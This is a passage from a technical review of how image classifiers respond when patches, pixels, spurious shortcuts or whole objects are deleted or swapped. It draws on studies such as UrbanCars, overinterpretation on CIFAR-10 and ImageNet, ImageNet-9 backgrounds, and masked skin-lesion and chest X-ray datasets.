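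Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if it can use any of several small sets of patches but quickly loses confidence when part of a set is missing. A compositional network builds its confidence from many patches, so its confidence falls gradually as they are removed. The distilled DeiT-S is fairly clearly disjunctive, with many small sets and few surviving subsets, and Swin-T is fairly clearly compositional. ConvNeXt-T has features of both. These are tendencies over thousands of photographs, and Jiang and colleagues point out that any of the networks may behave either way on a particular picture.

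Both kinds of network can keep the same prediction when one patch is removed. They differ roughly as the max and sum models do, though only in degree. A compositional network should lose some confidence with each deletion, while a disjunctive one may show little effect until every one of its small sets of patches is missing at least one patch.

### How much the counts depend on the method

The large numbers in the last column need careful interpretation. A set of six patches has only 62 smaller non-empty subsets, so ten such sets have at most 620 between them. ConvNeXt-T's average is more than eight times that. Either a minority of photographs with much larger sets account for most of the total, or the count includes the same subset several times when different orders of removal lead to it. In both cases, we can infer little about a typical photograph from the average.

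The filling also strongly affects the results. With grey in place of blur, the average number of subsets that keep at least half the confidence falls from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet-50. Swin-T's lead over ResNet-50 therefore shrinks from a factor of 24 to a factor of 6. Blur preserves large shapes and colours, and some of the gradual decline may come from networks that make good use of them. Swin-T declines more gradually than ResNet-50 with either filling, but it needs larger sets only with blur. With grey, it needs 7.0 patches and ResNet-50 needs 7.7.

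The threshold also depends on how confident the network was to begin with. With two classes, a network that is 99% sure of the intact picture can lose about 2.5 points of logit margin and still pass the 90% threshold, while one that is 60% sure can lose only about 0.25. The second network may need more patches because it is less confident, even if both use the evidence in the same way.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, raise the related objection that a "sufficient" set of patches need not produce the right label. If a network gives the full picture a 30% probability of "duck", a set needs to reach only 27% to count as sufficient, and another class may then score higher.

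### Normalisation and distillation

ConvNeXt-T was an outlier. It had many small sets, like the newer convolutional networks, but far more surviving subsets than they did. Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause by retraining ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with one part of the design changed at a time.

Smaller filters in ConvNeXt-T, and smaller attention windows in Swin-T, cut the number of subsets that keep half the confidence by about 40%. The researchers were surprised that the type of normalisation had a larger effect. Normalisation keeps a network's internal values in a workable range. Batch normalisation, standard in older convolutional networks, rescales each channel separately. Layer normalisation, usual in transformers, rescales all the channels of a picture together. Replacing layer with batch normalisation cut the count by almost 80% in both modified networks, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt-T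 and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin-T. Group normalisation, which also works across channels, did not have this effect.

Their explanation is that batch normalisation lets a few channels dominate. They compared the strongest responses in each channel of the last block, and the top channels stood out much more with batch normalisation. If a few channels provide most of the evidence for "duck", hiding the patch that drives one of them affects the prediction more than it would if many channels contributed. The measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it, because changing the normalisation affects much else in training.

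This is still stronger evidence than a comparison between finished networks, which differ in many ways at once. It also shows that the choice between convolution and attention does not decide whether a network is compositional. Normalisation alone does not decide it either. Both versions of DeiT-S use layer normalisation, yet learning from a convolutional network cut the count by about 80% there too. Apparently, a network that learns its teacher's answers can also learn to rely on a few patches, as its teacher does.

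Jiang and colleagues do not decide which behaviour is better. They suspect that reliance on a few local features makes a network easier to fool, and that gradual decline gives more sensible confidence levels when part of the object is hidden. But a disjunctive network may be useful when someone needs a firm answer despite an obstruction.

### How many pixels different networks need

Kelly and colleagues use ReX, the search tool that ranks pixels by responsibility, to find a small set of pixels that is enough for the network to give its original label when all other pixels are set to zero. This method uses neither the grid nor the confidence threshold. They applied it to 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, half of which had public labels. The table gives the average size of these pixel sets on the labelled half, as a percentage of the picture, for one network from each of five families.

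| Network | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| EVA Giant | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| ViT Large | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-152-D | 13.0 | 15.5 |
| Inception V4 | 22.4 | 26.1 |

EVA Giant, a transformer with a billion parameters, needs about a twentieth of a picture to classify it, while Inception V4, an older convolutional network, needs more than a fifth. Kelly and colleagues call the large networks "myopic" and suggest that needing so little of the picture may be a sign of overfitting.

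A less worrying explanation is that networks with small sets handle blank areas well. Almost every picture that ReX tests is mostly blank, and a network that handles blank areas badly will need more pixels to reach its label. EVA and ConvNeXt-V2, which have the smallest sets, both learned partly by predicting hidden parts of pictures. Kelly and colleagues say that set size seems to be a good indicator of how well a network handles such out-of-domain inputs. A small set shows that a network can reach its label from very few pixels, but it doesn't show that the other pixels have no effect when they are present.

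The sets were larger for misclassified photographs in all 15 networks. After allowing for differences between the networks, the increase was 2.6% of the picture's area, which is reliable but small compared with the gap between EVA Giant and Inception V4. Kelly and colleagues propose treating an unusually large set as a warning that a label may be wrong, but accept that this may have limited practical value. Photographs in which the object is small or partly hidden could be both harder to classify and harder to reduce to a few pixels, so the larger sets may have nothing to do with how the errors arose.

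### Do different networks use the same parts?

The sets also lie in different places. For a photograph of a seashell, most of the networks needed pixels near the top of the shell, while a ResNet-152 used a separate region altogether. Kelly and colleagues measure the overlap between two sets A and B with the Dice coefficient:

2 × |A and B| / (|A| + |B|)

The overlap score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixel in common. Among the best networks, one from each family, the average score ranged from 0.14 for EVA Giant and Inception V4 to 0.30 for ConvNeXt and ViT Large.

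These values, including the 0.14 for EVA Giant and Inception V4, may be low partly because the Dice coefficient also penalises differences in size. A set that covers 5.2% of a picture and lies entirely inside one that covers 22.4% has a coefficient of only 0.38. ReX also reports only its top-ranked set here, so two networks that can each use either the head or the tail of a duck would have no overlap if the search returned the head for one and the tail for the other.

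Jiang and colleagues used a more direct test. They took the regions that mattered most to one network, showed only those to another and measured its confidence. Regions chosen for older convolutional networks produced high confidence in all the others, but regions chosen for ConvNeXt produced much lower confidence in the older networks. The older networks seem to use a narrower range of features, most of which the newer ones can use too. In line with this, averaging the predictions of a ConvNeXt, a Swin transformer and a ResNet gave an accuracy of 82.9%, slightly better than the 82.1% that the best of them reached alone.

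Two networks can also need almost the same pixels and disagree about the label. Kelly and colleagues show a photograph of a room with a large screen, which EVA labels "home theater" and ConvNeXt-V2 Huge labels "television". The sets of pixels sufficient for each network's label are similar in size and in nearly the same place.

### Sets in which every single removal matters

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2026) searches for a "1-minimal" sufficient set, which preserves the predicted label but no longer does so if any one member is removed. Such a set has no redundant members that could hide the effect of a single deletion.

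The removed units are inside the network. In a convolutional network, they are the final feature maps, each of which records where a certain pattern occurs in the picture. In a transformer, they are the patch tokens that enter the last block. Setting these units to zero avoids putting grey squares in the photograph, but by that stage each token has already exchanged information with the tokens for the rest of the picture, so removing the token for a duck's head is not the same as hiding the head.

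To find a set, Khadka and colleagues borrow delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to cut a crashing input down to the part that causes the crash. In their example there are eight units, and the label depends on units 2 and 4:

1. Switching off units 1 to 4 changes the label, but switching off 5 to 8 does not, so the search discards 5 to 8.
2. Units 1 and 2 form one half of what remains, and 3 and 4 the other. Switching off either half changes the label, so the search moves on to single units.
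3. Unit 1 turns out to be unnecessary, and so does unit 3.
4. Units 2 and 4 remain. Switching off either one changes the label, and the search stops.

Discarding whole groups early can save many runs. In networks such as ResNet-50, where each feature map contributes separately to the logits, Khadka and colleagues test every unit only once. They state that the result is still 1-minimal, but it may not be if some units lower the label's margin. Suppose that units a, b and c add 1, 2 and −2.5 to the margin, which is 0.5 in total. Removing a makes the margin negative, so the search keeps it, and it keeps b for the same reason. Removing c raises the margin to 3, so the search removes it. Unit a is then no longer needed, because b alone gives a margin of 2, but the search does not test a again. A second pass over the remaining units would remove a.

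Even a truly 1-minimal set may not be the smallest, and there may be other 1-minimal sets that the search doesn't return. If units 2 and 4 were interchangeable, the search would discard one and return only the other. That unit would be indispensable within the returned set, but switching it off in the full network would change nothing.

Checking whether a set is indispensable in the intact picture requires a separate test. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* applies such a test to pixels. It uses "complete" sets, which are enough for the label by themselves and also change it when removed from the original picture. The paper notes that complete sets are generally larger than merely sufficient ones. Backup would have this effect, since a complete set has to include enough of every alternative that the network cannot fall back on what remains.

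## If removing a suspected spurious cue changes little, is the model free of it?

If a network predicts the same label after a cue is deleted, it may ignore that cue or it may have a backup. These possibilities are hard to tell apart with ordinary photographs because nobody has a list of the cues the network learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by assembling the images themselves and deciding how often each cue appears with the label. In such experiments, networks kept most of their accuracy when one spurious cue changed but lost most of it when two changed together.

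### Cars in misleading surroundings

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious cues, or shortcuts. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image has a car pasted onto a background, with a second object to its right. The car is the core cue, and the background and the object are the shortcuts. Urban cars usually appear in alleys or at crosswalks, next to fireplugs or stop signs, and country cars usually appear on forest or field roads, next to cows or horses.

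In the training images, each shortcut matches the type of car 95% of the time, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only the background conflicts in 4.75%, only the object conflicts in another 4.75%, and both conflict in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000 images. In the test images, all the combinations are equally common.

Li and colleagues calculate the accuracy a network would have if the combinations were as common as in training, then report how far accuracy falls below this when one or both shortcuts conflict with the car. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) rebuilds the dataset and repeats the measurements. Both studies test a ResNet-50 with ordinary training as a baseline for comparing remedies. The first row gives accuracy in per cent, and the others give the change in percentage points.

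| | Li and colleagues | Alavi |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the training mix | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| Background conflicts | −15.3 | −8.3 |
| Object conflicts | −11.2 | −10.1 |
| Both conflict | −69.2 | −61.4 |

In Alavi's version, the two separate losses add up to 18.4 points, less than a third of the joint loss. When both shortcuts pointed to the wrong label, the network was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random between two labels.

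The effect of changing one shortcut depends heavily on the other. Alavi's figures imply an accuracy of about 99.6% when both shortcuts match. Changing the background to the wrong type then lowers accuracy by about 9 points. If the object already conflicts, the same change lowers accuracy by about 51 points, from 88.4% to 37.1%. A tester who changed the background only on typical images would see the smaller drop.

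All of these figures come from swapping cues, not deleting them. Deletion should hurt performance less, because a blank background ideally adds no evidence for the other label. A network that fails these swap tests could therefore easily pass a deletion test.

### Adding up the evidence

Alavi explains the pattern with a simplified linear classifier. Its input consists of one number for the core cue and one for each shortcut, and every cue has a strength. If the core cue supports the true label, the classifier is right exactly when

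core + matching shortcuts − conflicting shortcuts > 0

where each term stands for the strengths of the cues concerned. The left side is the decision margin. Suppose the core cue has a strength of 0.5 and there are two shortcuts with a strength of 1 each. Alavi's rule covers only swaps, but it extends to deletions if we assume that a deleted cue contributes nothing to either label.

| Change to the image | Calculation | Margin | Label |
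|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 + 1 + 1 | 2.5 | correct |
| one shortcut deleted | 0.5 + 1 | 1.5 | correct |
| both shortcuts deleted | 0.5 | 0.5 | correct |
| one shortcut swapped | 0.5 + 1 − 1 | 0.5 | correct |
| both shortcuts swapped | 0.5 − 1 − 1 | −1.5 | wrong |

The shortcuts supply 80% of the margin in the intact image, yet deleting one or both doesn't change the label, and neither does swapping one. The classifier labels a sedan a country car only when both shortcuts favor the wrong class.

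The deletion result does not depend on these particular strengths. With all the shortcuts deleted, only the core cue is left, so the label stays correct if that cue has any strength, even if the two shortcuts had a strength of 100 each. In this model, deleting the shortcuts and checking the label can show only that the classifier can use the core cue. Testing whether the shortcuts can overrule it requires swapping them. The label stays correct after both swaps only if the core cue is stronger than the two shortcuts combined.

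The margin does show the reliance in every row, falling by 1 for each deleted shortcut and by 2 for each swapped one. Some tests, including some of Wang and Lu's on UrbanCars, replace a shortcut with one drawn at random. If the two types are equally likely, the margin falls by 2 in half the cases and stays the same in the rest. The average fall is 1, the same as for deletion, although the margin doesn't fall by 1 on any single image.

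Because these drops add up, the joint excess is zero, and testing the shortcuts one at a time is enough if the tester records the margin. It is not enough when either shortcut can substitute for the other. Suppose a shortcut counts as 1 when it matches, 0 when it is missing and −1 when it conflicts, and the margin is 0.5 plus twice the larger of the two values. The intact margin is again 2.5, but it stays at 2.5 when either shortcut alone is deleted or swapped. Deleting both lowers it to 0.5, and swapping both lowers it to −1.5. Only a group test can detect these shortcuts, even if the tester records the margin.

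### Why ordinary training favours the shortcuts

Alavi derives the strengths for two kinds of training data. In the first, every cue is sometimes wrong, the errors are independent, and the amount of data is unlimited. The strength of a cue is then

strength = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the share of training images in which the cue supports the true label. For a shortcut that matches 95% of the time, this is 2.94. Two of them together have a strength of 5.89, and a core cue can outweigh that only if it is right in more than 99.7% of the training images.

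Counting images makes this less surprising. Suppose a network using only the car would misclassify 1% of the 8,000 UrbanCars training images. In about 72 of those 80 images, both shortcuts indicate the right label. In about 20 other images, the car indicates the right label and both shortcuts indicate the wrong one. Following the shortcuts gives the right label in about 72 of these 92 images, so training to minimise errors favours the shortcuts over the car when they conflict.

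In the second kind of training data, every cue supports the right label without exception, so all cues are equally reliable. With long enough training, each cue's strength approaches proportionality to the square of its size in the input. A large shortcut can therefore outweigh a faint core cue, even though the core cue alone would give perfect accuracy.

Taken literally, the rule gets images with the same combination of cues either all right or all wrong. The real networks got 28% and 37% of the UrbanCars images right when both shortcuts conflicted, presumably because some cars are easier to recognise than others. The rule is more realistic if the strengths can vary from image to image.

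### Cats, dogs and four shortcuts

To test the rule on deep networks, Alavi trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10's tiny pictures. A program added four shortcuts to each picture, and each matched the animal 95% of the time. The last column gives the average change in the margin when one shortcut was swapped and the others still matched.

| Shortcut | Usual version for dogs | Usual version for cats | Change in margin |
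|---|---|---|---|
| corner patch | white | black | 7.5 |
| tint | slightly red | slightly blue | 3.6 |
| border | green | magenta | 7.4 |
| grating (faint stripes) | horizontal | vertical | 3.6 |

Over five training runs, the networks averaged 99.2% accuracy on new pictures with the same mix of shortcuts. When one shortcut conflicted, accuracy mostly stayed at 93% or higher, but it fell to 0% with the worst combination of conflicting shortcuts.

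The last column explains the contrast. If a swap reverses a shortcut's contribution, that contribution is half the change in the margin. By this measure, the four shortcuts together contribute about 11 points. Swapping the corner patch leaves a net 3.5 points from the shortcuts, so the label doesn't change. Swapping the border as well brings the net to −3.9, so the label would hold only if the animal contributed more than 3.9 points.

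Alavi also swapped the animal and left all four shortcuts as they were. None of the networks changed its answer to match the new animal. This result alone doesn't prove that the networks had learned nothing about cats and dogs. A core cue, like a spurious one, could have some influence and still be outweighed by four shortcuts that all favor the same answer.

The additive rule was accurate for these networks. Alavi trained 80 of them, five for each way of choosing which shortcuts to randomise during training. For every test picture, Alavi measured how much each single swap changed the margin, then added up these changes to predict the effect of swapping several shortcuts together. The accuracy predicted this way was off by 1 percentage point on average and by 16 at most. Using one average strength per shortcut, as in the table, was less reliable, with a typical error of about 3 points and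 a maximum of 70.

Single swaps therefore provided almost all the information needed to predict the failures, but only if the tester recorded the margin for each picture. This might not hold for natural images. Among pictures of the same animal, the four shortcuts varied independently, which probably makes it easier for a network to treat them separately. A network trained on photos of real lakes, reeds and ducks may combine these cues in more complicated ways.

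### A search that stops too early

A tester who doesn't know which shortcuts a network uses can try a list of possible edits. Alavi's search works in rounds:

1. It applies each edit to many pictures and measures the effect on the network. It also applies harmless edits, such as a little noise, for comparison.
2. It keeps the edits that have a significantly larger effect than the harmless ones, provided that they leave the animal unchanged.
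3. It trains a new network on pictures in which the shortcuts found so far are random, so that they no longer help to predict the label.
4. It repeats these steps with the new network, and stops when no further edit qualifies.

The effect in step 1 can be the average change in the margin or the share of labels that change. Alavi proves that using the share of labels can end the search too soon. In the example, the core cue has a strength of 1, each of two shortcuts has a strength of 0.8, and both shortcuts match in every picture, so the margin is 2.6. Swapping either shortcut lowers the margin to 1, so no label changes and the search stops in the first round. But swapping both lowers it to −0.6, and the classifier gets the labels wrong.

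The label-based search found all four shortcuts on cats and dogs, but in three of the five runs it missed the tint in the first round. Changing the tint altered only about 1% of the labels, and the harmless edits altered almost as many. The search found the tint once the new network could no longer use the stronger shortcuts.

The label-based search stopped too early in an extended experiment with eight shortcuts. Alavi added a second corner patch, a small mark, a coloured stripe and a checkerboard texture. The ordinary networks were right on 99.9% of pictures with the usual mix and on none when all eight shortcuts conflicted. Yet randomising any one shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the labels. In three of five runs, the label-based search found nothing and left the network unchanged. It found only the first corner patch in another run and all eight shortcuts in the remaining one. The margin-based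 search found all eight in every run, within two or three rounds.

In theory, the label-based search should work when the data contain enough exceptions, because in some pictures so many shortcuts already point to the wrong label that changing one more changes the predicted label. But such pictures can be very rare. If eight shortcuts are equally strong and the animal counts for little, one change can alter the predicted label only when at least three shortcuts already point to the wrong one. If each shortcut is wrong 5% of the time, this happens in about 0.6% of pictures, or six in a test of 1,000. A tester can learn more from single swaps by starting with pictures in which several other shortcuts already point to the wrong label.

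A small change in margin can also correctly show that a network barely relies on a cue, but this may not hold for the network that replaces it. In one of the runs with four shortcuts, randomising the grating changed the original network's margin by only 0.08. When a new network was trained with the other three shortcuts randomised, the same edit changed its margin by 2.97.

### From coloured borders to photographs

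Alavi found a similar pattern with more realistic images, made from photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. The background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and the presence or absence of a semi-transparent watermark matched it 90% of the time. A ResNet-50 classified 99.6% of images correctly when both shortcuts matched, 97.3% when only the watermark conflicted, 91.9% when only the background conflicted, and 66.5% when both did. A conflicting watermark therefore lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points when the background matched, which a tester might reasonably dismiss, but by 25.4 points when the background conflicted too.

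Larger networks with more pretraining did better but still relied on the shortcuts. When both shortcuts conflicted with the correct label, accuracy ranged from 54.7% for a ResNet-18 to 85.4% for a large CLIP vision transformer. One network's reliance on the shortcuts is therefore a poor guide to another's, but for any network with this pattern, finding no effect from swapping a single shortcut would be misleading.

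In all these tests, the researchers knew about the shortcut because they had put it there. Li and colleagues also found one that nobody had planned. Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. A tester with only those validation photographs could delete every part of every carton without discovering that networks use the watermark.

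To test for it, Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to all the validation photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%, while its accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The rise is the clearer evidence that ResNet-50 treats the watermark as a sign of a carton, and carton accuracy also rose in all the other networks they tested, including versions of CLIP. The overall fall is harder to interpret, because the watermark also covers part of each object. The average probability of "carton" rose by less than 8 percentage points, so many of the new errors may have had other causes.

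### Can testers change real cues this cleanly?

One objection to these experiments is that a program can replace a coloured border exactly, whereas many cues in real photographs are not separate objects. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, for example, the label is whether the person has blond hair, and gender is a spurious cue because few of the blond people are men. No edit can remove gender from a face without changing something else in the photograph.

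Alavi used image-generating models to attempt such edits and other AI models to check them. In one test of the cue "man", the check flagged 11 of 33 edits for changing the person's hair colour or identity. If a classifier changes its answer after an edit like that, the hair may be the reason. When editing backgrounds, a model that was free to alter the whole picture also redrew the bird or car in at least 75% of cases. Protecting the object from the edit almost eliminated this.

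A null result has a different weakness. The edit may not have changed the cue, in which case the tester learns nothing about the network from an unchanged output. In a trial on bird photographs, the checking model classified 92.5% of the edits as carried out, but a separate detector found the intended background in only 53% of those. None of the three editing methods could reliably add or remove a watermark.

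An edit can also change more than one cue. When Alavi used a generative model to repaint the background of UrbanCars images, it usually painted over the second object as well. A tester who treated this as a single swap would have edited both cues without realising it. Wang and Lu discard image pairs if the removal failed, substantially altered other content or left obvious artefacts. The remaining pairs are more trustworthy, but they may over-represent cues that are easy to remove.

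Almost any edit shifts the margin a little, so measuring it does not solve these problems. Alavi therefore tried placebos, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. In UrbanCars images that the network had classified confidently, a placebo lowered the margin by about 1.5 on average, while actually changing the shortcut lowered it by about 8. The original test compared edits only with slight blurring and brightness changes, and it wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebos across three datasets. In a later check, adding a placebo of the same kind to the comparison removed these false alarms. A small change in the margin is therefore weak evidence of reliance unless it exceeds the effect of a comparable placebo.

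The objection is a good reason not to expect the same numbers in natural photographs. But even when removing a cue changes little, the network may still rely on it. The artificial images include clear examples of this, and imperfect edits add other ways to reach the wrong conclusion.

### What a null result allows

The table assumes that the edit worked and damaged nothing else. Each conclusion applies only to the images in the test.

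| Test with no effect | What follows | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Single deletion, label | The network can keep its label without this cue. | The cue may supply most of the margin. |
| Group deletion, label | The remaining evidence is enough for the label. | The deleted cues may overrule that evidence when they conflict with it. |
| Single swap, label | This cue cannot overrule all the others. | Two conflicting cues may do so together. |
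| Group swap, label | The remaining evidence outweighs these cues. | They may still affect confidence, or decide the label when the core cue is hard to see. |
| Single deletion, margin | Losing this cue makes no difference while the others are present. | Another cue may be backing it up. |
| Group deletion, margin | Losing all these cues together makes no difference. | Their effects may cancel out, or the baseline may act like the original cues. |
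| Single swap, margin | The network treats both versions of the cue alike while the others are present. | Another cue may be backing it up. |
| Group swap, margin | Replacing all these cues together makes no difference. | Their effects may cancel out, or their presence may matter more than their version. |

Deletion and swapping can each reveal a dependence that the other misses. Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of the watermark affects the networks' predictions, even if its characters differ from those in the training photographs. Replacing one watermark with another could therefore have little effect even if removing it had a large one. Conversely, a classifier might treat grey fill as evidence for "urban" because it resembles a road. Deleting a city street would then barely change the margin, but replacing it with a forest road would change it more.

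The strongest evidence that a network is free of a set of cues would come from deleting and swapping the cues as a group, measuring the change in the margin, and comparing it with the change from placebo edits. Some test images should show the core cue small or partly hidden, because a weak shortcut is most likely to decide the label in those images. Testing each cue separately on the same images would help rule out effects that cancel in the group tests. These tests cover only the cues on the tester's list, and few testers would have listed the watermarks on the cartons before Li and colleagues noticed them.

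## What does it mean when a classifier still answers with most of the object gone?

A tester can hide the object and leave its surroundings, instead of removing a suspected shortcut. Suppose the tester covers the whole duck with grey and the network still answers "waterbird". The network may have learned to use the lake as a shortcut. But a lake is also fair evidence of a waterbird, and a person who couldn't see the duck might make the same guess. The network may also recognize the duck's outline if the grey patch has kept it, or it may answer "waterbird" for any picture with a large grey area. A single picture cannot show which explanation is right, because each would produce the same answer.

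### Confident answers from a few dozen pixels

The most extreme deletions leave almost nothing of the picture. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for minimal sufficient sets made of single pixels, with the dataset's average colour in place of all the others. They used backward selection:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and measure the network's confidence in its original label.
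2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least.
3. Repeat until the whole image is blank, and record the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold.

With a threshold of 99%, the sets for three convolutional networks averaged between 2.2% and 2.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture's 1,024 pixels, or about 22 to 26 pixels. Carter and colleagues also kept only the last 5% of pixels left after deletion in every test picture, about 51 pixels. ResNet18 classified 94.8% of these reduced pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% of the intact ones. With a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than guessing.

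Four people tried to label 100 such pictures. They got 19.2% right when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when shown 30%, and 68.2% when shown half. Carter and colleagues call cases like this "overinterpretation", meaning that a network confidently assigns a class based on pixels that mean nothing to people.

On ImageNet, removing pixels one at a time would take about 4 billion classifier runs per picture, so pixels were ranked by the gradient and masked 100 at a time. Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the picture to stay at least 90% confident. For a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo.

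The ImageNet sets clustered along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on backgrounds. But the gradient-based search also produced sets concentrated along the borders on CIFAR-10, where the original search had found different ones, so a set's location depends partly on the search method.

The sets also transfer badly between networks. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the remnants chosen for the first. If the remaining pixels held ordinary evidence, such as blue sky behind an aeroplane, the second network should have recognised much of it too. Backward selection tests so many combinations that it can find quirks in how one network responds to nearly blank pictures.

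### Do the remaining pixels hold real patterns?

Carter and colleagues argue that the 5% of a picture left after deletion still carries information about its class, because new networks can learn from it. They trained networks only on these remnants and tested them on remnants of new pictures. The networks were about as accurate as networks trained and tested on full pictures.

This evidence is flawed because the original network's prediction decided which pixels survived in both the training and test pictures, so the choice of pixels can reveal that prediction, much like the mask leakage that Rong and colleagues found. Leakage is especially likely because a ResNet20 reached 92.5% accuracy when trained and tested on full pictures, but 94.9% on remnants chosen by the more accurate ResNet18. A twentieth of a picture cannot hold more information about the label than the whole picture, so the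 extra accuracy probably came from ResNet18's choices.

Random pixels avoid this leak because their positions don't depend on any prediction. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of the pixels reached 50% to 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5% with a random tenth of the pixels and 71.4% with a chosen tenth. Much of the usable signal therefore remains even when the pixels are picked at random. Scattered pixels still give a coarse view of the object, so this signal need not come from the background.

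Carter and colleagues found that misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, and suggested that overinterpretation contributes to errors. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, using a different search and no confidence threshold. The size of the set therefore doesn't reliably indicate an error.

### Photographs without their objects

To study context directly, the tester has to remove the whole object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They removed the rectangle around each object and filled it with copies of a strip of the background. They avoided filling it with a generative model because the model might add an insect when completing a flower.

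The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on these background-only pictures after different kinds of training. Guessing among nine classes would give 11.1%.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on backgrounds alone (%) |
|---|---|
| backgrounds alone | 50.3 |
| intact photographs from ImageNet-9 | 40.5 |
| intact photographs from all of ImageNet | 17.8 |
| objects on black | 22.6 |
| objects on random backgrounds | 14.6 |

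The 50.3% shows only that backgrounds contain enough information to predict many of the labels, since this network was trained only on backgrounds. The 40.5% is evidence about networks trained on ordinary photographs, because that network learned a good deal from the backgrounds even though its training pictures included the objects. When a network was trained on all of ImageNet, the figure was only 17.8%, even though the backgrounds were just as informative.

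The network trained on objects against black scored 22.6%, even though it had never seen a real background. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the filled rectangle, whose size reveals the object's size. The ImageNet network scored lower, at 17.8%, so its score alone is weak evidence that it uses backgrounds.

A better comparison keeps the object and changes the background. Xiao and colleagues cut out objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges, so any difference in accuracy should come mostly from the background. The network trained on ImageNet-9 scored 73.8% with matching backgrounds and 53.6% with random ones. The network trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% and 76.3%, so it also uses backgrounds, but much less. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more data explained much of this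 improvement.

They also report that the network trained on ImageNet-9 *required* the background for about 35% of the test pictures, meaning that it classified the original correctly but failed when the object had a random background. This probably overstates the need for context, because most random backgrounds come from another class, so the test replaces one cue with another rather than deleting one. Cutting and pasting also lowers accuracy, which fell from 86.0% to 73.8% even when the new background came from the same class.

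### Skin without lesions and X-rays without lungs

Context matters more in medicine, where a network that has learned to recognise which camera or hospital an image came from may fail on new patients. Most of these studies report the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

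In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed the evidence for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in three steps. They blacked out the lesion along its outline, then covered it with a rectangle to hide the shape of its border, then enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels of a 299 by 299 picture, or about 70% of the area. They trained and tested a separate Inception-v4 classifier on each version, using two collections, one of 872 pictures and one of 2,594.

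Even with the largest rectangles, the overall AUC was above 0.67, the score of 157 dermatologists in an earlier study. The dermatologists judged a different set of 100 pictures, so chance, an AUC of 0.5, is a better reference. Bissoto and colleagues got that score when they trained and tested a network on completely black pictures, so anything above it must have come from the visible skin or the shape of the mask. They suspect the network used traces of how the pictures were taken, such as ruler marks, ink and dark corners.

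The rectangles may still have revealed information about the diagnosis. Melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles, and lesions too big for the standard rectangle got a bigger one, so the size of the rectangle could hint at melanoma. The rectangle also followed the lesion's position. Networks trained on one collection still beat chance on the other, which makes it less likely that they relied on a quirk of a single collection, but a clue from the rectangle's size would carry over to the other collection too.

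*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) avoided this leak by covering the centre of every chest X-ray with a black square of fixed size. Many early COVID-19 classifiers had learned from COVID-19 X-rays in one collection and other X-rays from different collections. Maguolo and Nanni trained AlexNet to identify which collection each X-ray came from, with most of the lungs hidden. Its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999 for every pair of the four collections. The AUC stayed above 0.92 when they used a smaller square but made the X-rays' proportions and contrast more alike.

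They then trained AlexNet to separate COVID-19 pictures from the rest, and took the test pictures without COVID-19 from a collection left out of training. The AUC fell to 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on the collection left out. AlexNet labelled nearly all the test pictures as COVID-19, apparently because it had learned to recognise the collections used in training and to put everything else in the COVID-19 class.

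Both studies trained new networks on masked pictures, so they show only that the data contain a usable shortcut. But there were other reasons to doubt the COVID-19 classifiers. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) reviewed 61 studies of models for COVID-19 scans and found that none had potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, underlying biases or both.

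### Training and testing on every version

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) investigated both the data and the model using five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays. One version was intact, two had the lungs removed, and two kept only the lungs. Each pair included one version masked with a precise outline and one masked with a rectangle. The researchers trained networks on each version and tested them on all five.

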